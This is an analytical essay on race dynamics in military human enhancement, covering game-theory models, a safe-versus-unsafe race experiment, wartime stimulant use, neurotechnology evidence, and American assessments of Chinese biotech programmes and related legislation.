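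The model has other gaps. Each lab picks one research share and never revises it, whereas real companies react to each other's releases. The labs earn nothing from customers during the race. The benchmark is what would be best for the labs collectively, but people outside them might prefer an even slower pace, or a faster one if they were waiting for a cure.

### A race in enhanced soldiers

Joachim Klerx brings human enhancement into this kind of analysis in the same Austrian volume that Dengg edited. In Klerx (2025), *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, two great powers each divide a budget between AI and human enhancement in every period. Spending raises a country's capability in the chosen field. A country gets a payoff α if its lead in AI exceeds some threshold and β if its lead in enhancement does, and it pays its costs, C:

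payoff = α (if far enough ahead in AI) + β (if far enough ahead in enhancement) − C

Klerx defines several kinds of equilibrium but doesn't solve the game for any of them, and he gives no values for the payoffs, thresholds or costs. He suggests that if one field were clearly more valuable, both powers might invest heavily in it. He also thinks fear of the other's advantage could lead both to over-invest, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

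Neither outcome follows from the payoff as he writes it. Suppose two equally able countries must each spend their whole budget on one field. If both choose AI, neither gets ahead and both have wasted the money. Either would do better by switching to enhancement, where it would lead unopposed, as long as β exceeds the cost. The payoff does not create a prisoner's dilemma either, because a country that falls behind loses only what it has spent. If its rival is certain to spend the full budget on enhancement, its best response is to spend nothing in that field.

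The formula produces a dilemma only if it includes a penalty for being behind. Suppose a programme costs 1, a lead is worth 3 and trailing means a loss of 2. A country whose rival has no programme gains 3 − 1 = 2 by starting one. A country whose rival has one loses 1 by matching it and 2 by not matching it. Both therefore build programmes, and each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. The penalty for trailing matters more here than the prize, and nobody has measured that penalty for enhanced soldiers.

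Klerx's model also has no choice of safety level. He warns in the text that an arms race could speed up enhancement at the expense of ethical and safety checks, and he suggests adding a penalty for moving too fast, but the equations don't include one. He does add the idea of a shared budget, under which a government worried about enhanced soldiers could respond with AI or drones instead of enhancing its own soldiers. Rivalry therefore need not lead to a race in soldier enhancement.

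### An experiment with paired players

All of these models assume that players respond to incentives as the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each player acted as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

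Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units of an experimental currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few pence per round, and always earned more by playing unsafe, whatever the other player did. But playing unsafe exposed the winner, or both players in a tie, to the risk of a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

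Two players who always chose Safe could expect about £1.18 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about £1.22 each when the maximum risk was 10%, 54p when it was 60% and 14p when it was 90%. It was therefore reasonable for both to choose Unsafe in the 10% group, but doing so left them much worse off in the other two. Each player was still tempted, because a single Unsafe move in nine rounds would win the whole prize against someone who always chose Safe, at a risk of only 10% even in the 90% group.

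Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

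The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first participants had not behaved as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which differed significantly from each of the other groups in direct comparisons. But the groups also differed in nationality, with people from South Africa making up 69% of the 10% group, 43% of the 90% group and 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

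They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so it is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals, with the odds of an unsafe move roughly twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

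Even the copying result is less solid than it first looks. The researchers had registered in advance a kind of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move, and the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also caution that these are associations, not measured effects of one move on the next, because each player's move depends on the whole history of the game.

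The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind did tend to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the fullest analysis, this link was significant when the researchers accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when they left them out (p = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had just played safe. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe moves put people ahead, so a player's position partly reflects earlier risk-taking. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that it does.

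Fernández Domingos and Han built a simulation in which players imitate successful strategies. Always playing unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy was to open with an unsafe move and then copy the rival. At 90%, it was to open with a safe move and then copy the rival. The simulation roughly reproduced people's levels of unsafe play, but Fernández Domingos and Han chose its strategies after seeing how people had played, so the match is not an independent test.

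### From a £2 prize to a state

Participants in the experiment always had a rival, so the results can't show that competition caused the unsafe play. Unsafe moves always earned more in the round, and some participants might have chosen them even without a rival. A version in which people played alone for a fixed prize would help to separate the desire for higher earnings from the fear of losing to a rival.

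The risk in the experiment was also private, since the winner's setback did not affect a player who lost, whereas in the models of Armstrong and Gan a disaster hurts everyone. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make rivals hold back. It is more relevant to enhanced soldiers, because a harmful drug mostly hurts the army that issues it. But the participants risked their own money, while the officer who approves a drug does not usually take it, which could make an army less careful than a player in the game.

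A government might take much greater risks than these players to avoid defeat, because losing a war is far worse than losing £2. Or it might take fewer, since it has scientists, lawyers and months to think, while the players had two minutes per move. The players couldn't talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other, but they didn't need inspections because the screen showed them every move their rival had made. A defence ministry can't see every move its rival makes, so it might cut corners because it wrongly believes its rival has.

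The finding most likely to apply outside the experiment is fairly modest. Strangers with no history of hostility, playing for small sums, tended to respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, so a race to the bottom doesn't require hatred or an unusual taste for gambling. This makes it more plausible that officials would do the same, but doesn't show how often they would or how far they would go.

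Role-playing games offer a richer setting but less control. In Intelligence Rising, players explore possible futures for advanced AI and can take a wide range of actions, including negotiating. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by people who have run the game, reports that participants hold very different views of how AI might progress. The facilitators say that running the game made them more aware of how uncertain the outcome is, and that they swing between pessimism and optimism about it.

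## How much advantage enhancement gives a soldier

Whether a defence ministry needs to hurry, and what risks are worth taking, depends on how much better an enhanced soldier would fight. No ministry has a figure for this, whereas players in the race experiment knew that each unsafe move would gain them half a step. Researchers know most about drugs that keep tired people awake and least about gene editing. Even with the drugs, they have measured alertness far more often than success in combat.

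### What is ready to use

Davis and colleagues list 21 technologies with military uses, from exoskeletons and modafinil to heritable gene edits, and rate them on the technology readiness scale, which describes how close a technology is to routine use. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, 4 to 6 prototypes for the field, and 7 to 9 systems ready to deploy.

The table is a rough guide to what armies might be able to issue, and a high rating does not imply a large benefit. It includes cochlear implants, which surgeons have fitted to deaf patients for decades but which would do nothing for a soldier who hears normally. A single entry for brain-computer interfaces covers both patients and healthy users, though a device may help a paralysed patient long before it is any use to an infantryman. The table gives no sources for its ratings and leaves out caffeine and electrical brain stimulation.

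### Caffeine, amphetamine and modafinil

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. Amphetamine slows the removal of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in alertness and reward, which helps explain why it can produce confidence and addiction as well as wakefulness. Modafinil also seems to act partly through dopamine, though pharmacologists are less sure how it works.

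The evidence for amphetamine is strongest in people who have lost sleep. According to *Sleep deprivation*, a medical review, numerous studies have found that it keeps them alert and vigilant. American aircrew took dextroamphetamine, a form of the drug, during the air raids on Libya and in the Gulf War. The review also lists hallucinations, dependence and toxic effects from repeated doses, which limit its use.

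The evidence is much less encouraging for healthy, rested people. Harbich and Kunze (2025), in *Human Enhancement*, a chapter of the Austrian volume that Dengg edited, strongly advise healthy people against long-term use of such drugs. They know of no clinical studies that meet modern drug-research standards and found an overall benefit. Drug companies normally run trials on patients with a particular illness, so an army can learn little from a drug's approval about how it affects a healthy soldier. A drug can help a pilot who has missed a night's sleep without helping one who slept well, so this is consistent with the findings on sleep loss.

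People who take these drugs are also poor judges of their effect. Methamphetamine, a stronger relative of amphetamine, lets people keep up monotonous, tiring work for considerably longer. It also makes them feel more creative and mentally capable, but a German health agency quoted by Harbich and Kunze reports that this improvement is usually not real. An army that relied on its soldiers' own reports would therefore overestimate the drugs' benefits.

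Harbich and Kunze are wary of modafinil as well. European doctors prescribe it for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly, and the instructions for use list about 70 side effects, from headaches to anxiety and tremor. Most of these are uncommon, so a more serious objection is that researchers can predict a drug's average effect on a group but not its effect on a given person. An infantry company might accept a few bad reactions in return for a good average effect, but most fighter aircraft have only one pilot, so nobody else on board could take over if that pilot reacted badly.

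Better drugs may come, though probably slowly. Harbich and Kunze cite industry figures that only one in 5,000 to 10,000 promising substances reaches the market, after about 14 years. An army could save some of that time by skipping trials, but companies also rely on trials to discover that most candidates don't work.

### Amphetamine in the Second World War

The Second World War provides the fullest record of armies issuing an enhancement drug on a large scale. Germany was the first to do so, with methamphetamine sold under the brand name Pervitin. Otto Ranke, a German army doctor who saw fatigue as his main enemy, had come across a claim that it raised lung capacity by 20%. Isegoria's *The adversary he was determined to defeat was fatigue* quotes a history of how he gave volunteers Pervitin, caffeine, Benzedrine (a brand of amphetamine) or a dummy pill without telling them which. He tested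 90 medical officers at first, and later 150.

Use of Pervitin spread faster than research on it. Literary Hub's *The Doctor Who Made Addicts of the Nazis* reports that young medical officers soon expected miracles from the drug and took more and more, a trend that Ranke's tests had helped to start. German commanders thought it suited a fast advance that kept tank crews from sleeping regularly, and the armed forces had issued more than 35 million tablets by 1941. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* records that Allied sources described German troops as "heavily drugged, fearless and berserk".

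In *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*, Pugh (2016) traces British officers' interest in stimulants to August 1939, just before the war, when Group Captain Robert Saundby asked the RAF's doctors whether a "harmless stimulant" could let aircrews work without rest for abnormally long periods. The doctors thought Benzedrine was probably the most powerful drug for the purpose. A month later they barred pilots on duty from using it, because even small amounts could cause alarming symptoms in some people.

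News that German troops had used stimulants in France in 1940 brought the question to the Chiefs of Staff. Sir Edward Mellanby, who ran the government's Medical Research Council, wrote that September that he was inclined to turn the drugs down unless the advantages were very great. His council's report, which the chiefs discussed the same month, found that Benzedrine improved wakefulness and wellbeing but recommended it only for emergencies. Scientists then ran two more batches of tests, some at simulated altitude.

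In May 1941 Frederick Bartlett, an expert on fatigue, reviewed the results for the RAF. He concluded that Benzedrine did not raise performance but made it fall less, by keeping people awake and interested in their task. In a hypothetical case that fits his conclusion, a rested air gunner notices 90 of 100 warning signs with or without the drug, while a tired one notices 60 without it and 80 with it. Bartlett added that the drug was no substitute for sleep, that airmen should not take it regularly, and that each man should try it on the ground first.

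Roland Winfield, an RAF medical officer, then tested Benzedrine in the air. He started with long sea patrols in 1941 and went on to 20 bombing sorties, which he reported on in September 1942. He found that crews were most vulnerable on the way home, when the excitement of the attack had worn off and they felt they could relax. Benzedrine seemed to help, especially with gunners, and he thought the whole crew could safely take it, even on every operation of a six-month tour. He thought caffeine, which bomber crews had used since the start of the war, often had little effect, though the Pathfinders, who led the bombers to their targets, continued to prefer it.

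Winfield's trials had a serious weakness, because he knew which airmen had taken the drug, although the airmen did not. An observer who expects a pill to work may see livelier behaviour and record it as better performance. But Winfield observed men under fire on real missions, which no laboratory could reproduce.

According to *‘Not … like a rum-ration’* (Pugh, 2017), the Royal Navy was the first service to approve Benzedrine, in September 1941. Its ships carried doctors who could supervise the drug's use, and their crews might go for days without relief. In 1942 the RAF's vice chief, Sir Wilfrid Freeman, told the prime minister's office that giving the drug to overworked crews would "whip the tired horse", and that doctors would have to test every pilot's reaction. The RAF approved it that November, after Winfield's report, and ordered further trials.

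### Why the Allies adopted it

Historians disagree about the reason. Rasmussen (2011), in *Medical science and the military*, argues that the tests never gave solid grounds for approving amphetamine and came too late to be decisive anyway. He says British and American military men adopted it because they saw that it increased confidence, aggression and morale. A Canadian study seems to support him. McGill University reports that soldiers on amphetamine did no better on long marches and obstacle courses than soldiers without it, but did them more exuberantly.

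Pugh disputes this for the RAF. He finds that its doctors and senior officers wanted Benzedrine for wakefulness and worried about its effects on mood. In 1943 the Air Ministry warned crews that the drug could make a man feel "on top of things" while he was making all sorts of mistakes. Veterans also remembered it almost entirely as a way to stay awake, and called the tablets "wakey-wakey" pills.

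For the RAF, the sequence of events favours Pugh, since approval followed Bartlett's review and Winfield's flights. The veterans' memories are weaker evidence because, as Pugh acknowledges, people interviewed decades later tend to forget how they felt. Rasmussen's claim also covers other services, where some officers were much less careful. According to the NZ Herald, a senior doctor in one of Montgomery's armoured corps authorised "pep tablets" in October 1942, before El Alamein, on the grounds that experiments had "definitely proved" them a powerful weapon, though Bartlett had reached no such conclusion.

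The rules also loosened in practice. Britain bought an estimated 72 million tablets for its forces, though nobody knows how many the RAF's crews took. Squadron doctors, some of them responsible for 2,000 people, probably had no time for the ground tests that were meant to be central to the policy, and Pugh found no airman who recalled one. A bomb-aimer remembered that he could ask for one or two pills after a briefing. Some men took them on every trip, some only on the longest flights, and others refused. Several complained of headaches or sleepless nights afterwards, and one compared the next day to a hangover.

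This is a less clear case of imitation than it first appears. British leaders paid more attention to stimulants after the German victories of 1940, and Mellanby pressed the navy to consider research that November. American scientists moved faster. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the physiologist Andrew Ivy proposed tests of Benzedrine within days of the United States entering the war. But the RAF had considered using stimulants before it knew what Germany was doing, and it took more than two years after finding out to approve them. When it dropped a safeguard, the reason seems to have been a shortage of doctors' time, not a wish to keep up with Germany.

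The British knew that German tank crews had taken pills and won, but they could not tell how the same crews would have done without them. The Luftwaffe could observe its own pilots, and it soon gave the drug up because it seemed to make them overconfident and less attentive to detail, according to McGill University. A military that copies a rival's choice on such limited evidence can copy a mistake.

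Durham, in *Benzedrine Sulphate used in War Operations*, notes little evidence that impairment from Benzedrine caused any major wartime disaster. Soldiers may well have taken tens of millions of amphetamine tablets without much helping or harming the war effort. It is also hard to blame the military for the American amphetamine epidemic of the 1940s to 1960s, which Rasmussen (2008), in *America’s First Amphetamine Epidemic 1929–1971*, attributes mainly to medical treatment.

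### Electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain

Doctors can also change brain activity without drugs. In the mildest methods, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the head, which may make nerve cells slightly more or less likely to fire. Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head and is strong enough to make cells fire directly. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons put electrodes inside the brain.

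Most of the good evidence comes from patients. Magnetic stimulation can relieve depression, and about 100,000 people have had deep brain implants, mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Harbich and Kunze doubt that much of this will help healthy soldiers. They see no advantage in magnetic stimulation over drugs, and operators have to adjust the strength of the stimulation for each person. Magnetic stimulation causes few side effects apart from headaches, but deep implants can alter a patient's personality.

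Chinese military doctors have made a more hopeful and more specific claim than American intelligence has made about enhanced Chinese troops. The Air Force Medical University hosted a conference on aerospace medicine in Xi'an in November 2026. Global Times' *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026) reports advice from Yang Liu, a specialist at the university, but cites no trial. According to Yang, pilots train with breathing exercises and biofeedback before missions, and brief stimulation with a very weak current between or after missions can quickly relieve mental fatigue.

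The article, in a state-run newspaper, does not mention how many pilots received the current, how anyone measured their fatigue or how much it fell. It is also unclear whether squadrons use the method routinely. A fair test would include a second group of pilots who wear the same electrodes with the current off, since sitting quietly for twenty minutes after a difficult flight may itself make pilots feel better. Even if the claim is true, it describes faster recovery in tired pilots, not a boost for rested ones. Bartlett described the effect of Benzedrine in much the same way.

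The same conference featured a simulator that teaches pilots to recognise illusions, such as mistaking dark desert for the night sky. Another system tracks trainees' eyes and stress levels and points out weaknesses in their attention. These training aids don't alter the pilot's body, but they may do more for flight safety than the electrodes, because a pilot who mistakes the ground for the sky can crash even when he is alert.

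In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme, which funded research on whether stimulating nerves outside the brain could help people learn skills faster. One candidate was the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem down through the neck. Doctors have stimulated it for about three decades to treat epilepsy.

A device that reliably improved learning would be valuable because soldiers would keep the skill after taking it off. Unlike a wakefulness drug, it would also help people who are rested. But as far as is publicly known, no such device has become a standard part of American military training. Harbich and Kunze consider vagus nerve stimulation worse than drugs as an enhancement because its effect is vague and the equipment is expensive. Their judgement is based on implants that lift mood, so it does not settle whether a cheaper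 device worn on the skin could speed up learning.

### Brain-computer interfaces

In a brain-computer interface, a computer learns to match the brain's electrical signals to intentions. Paralysed people can benefit greatly. Harbich and Kunze describe a DARPA system that lets patients move an artificial hand, drink from a glass and sometimes tell which finger someone is touching.

A brain interface is useful to a healthy soldier only if it adds to what they can already do with their hands and voice. Harbich and Kunze judge that even the most spectacular results in patients remain far behind what healthy people can do unaided. DARPA's N3 programme, which started in 2018, aimed to remove one obstacle for healthy users by reading from the brain and sending signals to it without surgery. One hope was that soldiers could control several drones at once. Davis and colleagues list N3 among the strengths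 of American research, but its inclusion does not show that it worked. In 2024, Harbich and Kunze estimated that useful applications of non-surgical interfaces for healthy people were still five to ten years away.

Implants pick up much clearer signals but require brain surgery. In January 2024, Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted a device with 1,024 electrodes in its first patient, and newspapers reported within months that about 85% of the electrodes had stopped working. Harbich and Kunze compare the device's electrode count with the 16 billion nerve cells in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Even with all 1,024 working, there would be roughly one electrode for every 16 million cells.

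The comparison counts less against brain-computer interfaces than it seems to, because moving a cursor does not require a reading from every cell, and one early patient is a poor basis for a forecast. Harbich and Kunze are also not entirely consistent. They rule out any relevant military use of the interfaces until at least the middle of the century, which is hard to reconcile with useful products for healthy people by the mid-2030s. Their stronger, practical objection is that the operation is long, complex and uncertain, which is hard to justify for a healthy soldier who could use a joystick.

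*AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the American air force is working with the company Neurable on a $1.2 million project to find out whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness. The headphones would not make anyone think faster, but a commander who knew which pilot was exhausted could send a different one, and might gain more from that than from giving the exhausted pilot a pill.

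### Blood, metabolism and genes

Unlike drugs for wakefulness, changes to the blood can help people who are fully rested. During long efforts, muscles depend on oxygen carried by red blood cells. Transfusions and the hormone erythropoietin (EPO) both raise the number of red cells, which is why endurance athletes have used them to cheat. The extra cells thicken the blood and can increase the risk of clots. A soldier who is dehydrated, wounded or immobile for hours in a vehicle might be at greater risk than a cyclist under a team doctor's care.

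Davis and colleagues imagine troops who could deploy to high mountains without first getting used to the altitude. This would be a real advantage if it let a unit arrive days before its enemy expected, but they describe it as a possibility, not as something an army has achieved. Gains measured on a laboratory treadmill may also shrink considerably in the field, where soldiers carry heavy loads, stop often and have to shoot accurately at the end of a march.

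Gene editing could in principle make such changes last, along with any side effects. Doctors could, for example, edit some of an adult's cells so that the body made more red blood cells. Davis and colleagues suggest that edits might one day improve night vision, endurance or resistance to disease. No one knows how large any of these gains would be in healthy soldiers. Many qualities that armies want, such as stamina and good judgement, depend on large numbers of genes, so one edit would probably change them very little.

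### From alertness to victory

Even if one of these methods worked well, the gain could shrink at each of several steps between a better laboratory score and a better result in battle.

Imagine a bomber force in which a night fighter attacks 5% of aircraft on each flight. A sleepy gunner spots the fighter half the time and one on Benzedrine spots it 60% of the time. Half of the aircraft that get a warning escape, and the rest are shot down, along with every aircraft that gets no warning. The chances of losing an aircraft on one flight are then:

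- without the drug: 5% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.75%
- with the drug: 5% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 3.5%

The gunner is now 20% better at his job, but losses have fallen by only about 7%, which saves one aircraft in every 400 flights. Over thirty flights, a crew's chance of surviving rises from about 32% to 34%. Any of the crew would be right to want the pill. An air marshal would welcome it too, but it would not change who won the air war, and he might gain more from better radar.

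A simple model of combat leads to a similar estimate for soldiers on the ground. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed during the First World War that, when every soldier can fire at any enemy, a force's strength is the quality of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. By that rule, making every soldier 10% more effective is worth about the same as having 5% more soldiers. A force outnumbered two to one would need soldiers four times as effective as the enemy's to match it. Davis and colleagues argue that a small American force with exoskeletons, cognitive enhancement and displays that help with aiming might outmatch a much larger one. If so, most of the advantage would probably come from the aiming displays, since keeping a soldier awake cannot make him four times as effective as a rested enemy.

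The enemy can also respond without using the same drug. It can rotate units so that fresh troops face enhanced but tired ones, or attack a day later, when the drug has worn off and its users need to sleep. It can also buy better machines, which improve much faster than people do. For this reason, Harbich and Kunze expect enhancement to have no decisive influence on war, and consider it already outdated compared with automation.

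Wakefulness matters most when a tired person's mistake could be disastrous and nobody can take over. A bomber pilot on a long night flight is a good example. In April 1942, seven months before it approved Benzedrine, the RAF stopped putting a second pilot in its heavy bombers because it could not train enough pilots.

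## How beliefs about rivals raise military spending

A government can spend money on enhancing soldiers without knowing whether enhancement works, as long as officials believe a rival might succeed first. The best-documented example is the American debate about Chinese military biotechnology. Analysts read the writings of Chinese officers, who had themselves been reading about American research. Officials and commissioners then issued public warnings based on those writings, and Congress and the Commerce Department acted.

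### What Chinese officers imagined and what they funded

According to *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020), Chinese strategists expect AI to make battles faster and more complicated, and they fear that human commanders won't keep up. Some therefore want to improve commanders as well as computers, by giving commanders modafinil, magnetic brain stimulation or a direct link between brain and machine.

Several of these strategists held senior posts. In 2015 Major General He Fuchu, then head of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, said biotechnology would become the new "strategic commanding heights" of military competition. He also forecast weapons that would interfere with people's consciousness. Other texts are much less authoritative. In 2016 a doctoral student at the same academy named Crispr as one of three main technologies for enhancing soldiers and urged China to "grasp the initiative".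 Kania thinks practical use of gene editing for this purpose is still some way off. Wu Haitao, a researcher at the academy, imagined networks of linked brains that would speed up command. He admitted that the technology was far from mature but predicted that it would "inevitably" surpass existing systems.

In *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology And Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare*, Wortzel (2022), a retired US Army colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, pays close attention to who wrote each source. He gives most weight to *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers. The most inflammatory passages he found came from individuals such as Zhang Shibo, a retired general, and Du Chao, a colonel, neither of whom Xi Jinping promoted after reorganising the army in 2016. Study groups at the military academies were calmer, and one rated natural epidemics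 and major war as more likely dangers to China than biological terrorism.

Funded research is firmer evidence than forecasts. The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, has a science and technology branch that funds a biology programme that includes projects on brain science and human enhancement. A team at the National University of Defence Technology has studied brain-computer interfaces for more than 20 years, so it started well before DARPA's N3 programme. By 2020 people using its interfaces could drive a vehicle or operate a robot with signals read from the scalp. Kania also notes that Chinese military hospitals and institutes carry out a large share of the country's Crispr research, which worries her because the army is interested in enhancement. But Chinese scientists have mostly used Crispr in farming and medicine, and an army hospital may just be treating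 patients.

Xi has criticised some Chinese officers for "five incapables", including an inability to judge a battlefield situation or decide on an operation. Wortzel suggests that the army's enthusiasm for AI in command may be partly a way to make up for such weaknesses. If so, the army's motive is not only to outdo the Americans, and an American analyst could misread its use of AI as a plan to create superior officers.

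### Ratcliffe's claim of human testing

American warnings went further than the Chinese texts. In August 2019, *Weaponizing Biotech*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that the PLA was sponsoring research on gene editing and human enhancement. In December 2020, John Ratcliffe claimed in the *Wall Street Journal* that China had conducted human tests on its troops. He attributed the claim to American intelligence but gave no date, unit, method or result, and no proof has become public since.

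"Human testing in the hope of biological enhancement" could mean very different things. It could mean that Chinese doctors gave volunteers modafinil and measured how long they stayed awake, much as the RAF did with Benzedrine in 1941. It could also mean that they edited soldiers' genes, which would be a grave new step. His claim could easily be true of drug trials and false of gene editing, but newspaper readers who saw the phrase "super soldiers" probably pictured gene editing.

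Ratcliffe may well have had evidence that he couldn't publish, since intelligence agencies protect their sources, but outsiders can't tell whether a claim based on secret evidence is well supported. He also had a policy to defend, because he said in the same article that he had moved resources within the $85 billion annual intelligence budget towards China. Enhanced soldiers were only one part of his case, alongside the theft of trade secrets and pressure on members of Congress, so the article does not show that fear of enhancement led him to move the money.

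Officials remained concerned after Ratcliffe left office. According to the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, the Pentagon included enhanced soldier performance among the fields of biotechnology that concerned it in its 2021 report to Congress on the Chinese military. Ratcliffe returned to government in January 2025 as director of the CIA.

### The commission's warning and its sources

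Three months later NSCEB published its report. Congress had created the commission in 2022, and Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield* (2025) names some of its members, including Senator Todd Young, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Michelle Rozo, who had led biotechnology policy at the Pentagon and was now a vice president of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. They knew the subject, but some of them also worked in fields that would benefit from more spending on it.

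The evidence about Chinese industry is strong. In 2010 American researchers published 45% of the most highly cited papers on synthetic biology, and Chinese researchers 13%. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7% and the Chinese share had risen to 60%. Chinese drug companies started 3% of the world's clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023.

The evidence about soldiers is much weaker. The unsourced sentence about super-soldiers also describes them as having "fused human and artificial intelligence". The sentence before it, about China's plans for "biotechnology-powered troops", cites a 2024 report by a State Department advisory board. In another passage, the commissioners concede that super-soldiers "may sound like science fiction today" but say that the Chinese Communist Party has long called for "population improvement" and has backed research into the genetics of intelligence. They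 cite an essay on editing embryos in China and a 2003 news story about a call for a more balanced population. They add that experts interpret this as a willingness to pursue eugenics, citing an Associated Press report on birth control and sterilisation among Uyghurs. These three sources are about births and population, not soldiers.

Much of the remaining case relies on imagined scenarios. In one, which the commissioners label as fiction, China withholds a cancer drug during a crisis over Taiwan. In another, enemy soldiers with edited genes and brain implants attack before American leaders can act. Neither scenario is evidence that anyone is building such soldiers. However, the commissioners reviewed classified material, so they may have known more than they could publish.

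They asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years and warned that any smaller amount risked "hamstringing" American innovation. The money was mainly meant to draw private capital into biotechnology companies. Their main defence proposals were factories for biological products that the military needs, limits on American investment in China, and ethical principles. They gave three military research projects as examples, but only one aimed to enhance service members. It was an air force study of gut bacteria, which might lead to probiotics that reduce stress and increase alertness. The others concerned bacteria that glow near landmines and batteries made from biological materials. Although the prospect of super-soldiers made the request more alarming, most of the money would not have gone to enhancing soldiers.

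Klarenberg (2025), in *The Pentagon Is Using a Fabricated Chinese Threat*, makes the most direct attack on the commission's report. Writing for MintPress News, a partisan outlet, he argues that the commission offers little concrete evidence that Chinese super-soldier programmes exist. Judging by the published sources, he is right, but "fabricated" goes too far, because Chinese officers have written at length about enhancement and the Chinese army has paid for research on it. He also accuses Washington of pushing for human experimentation, but the commission's first defence proposal would have the Pentagon set principles on consent, reversibility and heritable treatments.

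Axios also quoted the warning, and Dov Zakheim, one of the commissioners, made the case again in an opinion article for The Hill. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, a summary from another Washington think tank, repeated the figures for Chinese growth. Someone who read all of these might think several sources agreed, although they all drew on one report.

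### Whether delay means decline

In October 2025 Davis and colleagues urged the United States to move faster on human augmentation, writing, "Delay is not neutrality; delay is decline." They argue that China's army can quickly adopt discoveries from civilian laboratories and that China permits experiments American rules would slow or forbid, while American work is scattered across many agencies without a common strategy. They want a national initiative led by the White House, more money for neural interfaces, exoskeletons and gene therapies, and a status for human augmentation like that of cyber or space warfare.

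They accept that the United States still leads in the underlying science. Their account of Chinese military projects relies heavily on phrases such as "reportedly" and "reports indicate", and their main example of Chinese permissiveness is He Jiankui, whom the Chinese authorities condemned. His case shows that oversight failed, but it is poor evidence that the state wanted edited children, let alone edited soldiers.

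Delay leads to decline only if the technology works and a late start is hard to make up. A late start is not hard to make up when the technology is a drug that any army can buy. Waiting can also be useful, because a rival that goes first bears the failures.

Fear can nevertheless make it reasonable to start early. Imagine a government that has no wish to lead and only wants to avoid falling behind. Let p be the chance that a rival will field an enhancement that works, L the loss from having no answer to it, and C the cost of a programme that would prevent the loss. The programme is worth starting if:

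p × L > C

If the programme costs $1 billion and the loss would be $10 billion, the government should start once it thinks the chance of that loss is above 10%. But if officials imagine losing a war, at a cost of $1 trillion, they should start at anything above 0.1%. An unproven newspaper claim can easily persuade someone that the chance is 0.1%.

At that point the argument hardly depends on the rival, and the same calculation would justify a programme for almost any technology with an imaginable military use. The mistake is usually setting L too high, since an army that lacks a wakefulness drug loses far less than a country that loses a war. The calculation also leaves out the rival's response. If an American programme leads China to start one, the precaution itself has raised p.

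Davis and colleagues try to avoid this by pairing speed with restraint. They want allies to back their proposed bans with sanctions and export controls, and eventually to bring rivals into talks on transparency. The combination is sensible, but Chinese planners may find the speed more convincing than the restraint. They can read about a new White House initiative in the newspapers, but would find it much harder to check whether American laboratories were keeping to their ethical limits.

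### New laws and a very large budget

Congress has acted mainly against Chinese suppliers. On 18 December 2025 President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy. It contains the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from giving contracts to firms that use those companies' products to carry out the work. According to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026), the White House budget office must publish the list of companies by December 2026. Earlier drafts named particular Chinese companies, but the final version lets officials choose and allows companies to ask to come off the list.

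The commission had recommended a ban of this kind, but only after members of Congress introduced the first BIOSECURE bill in early 2024. K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026), another law firm's guide, attributes the act to fears that foreign adversaries could obtain genetic data on Americans or gain influence over supply chains. The act also limits the use of federal grants and loans, but it does not set up a human enhancement programme.

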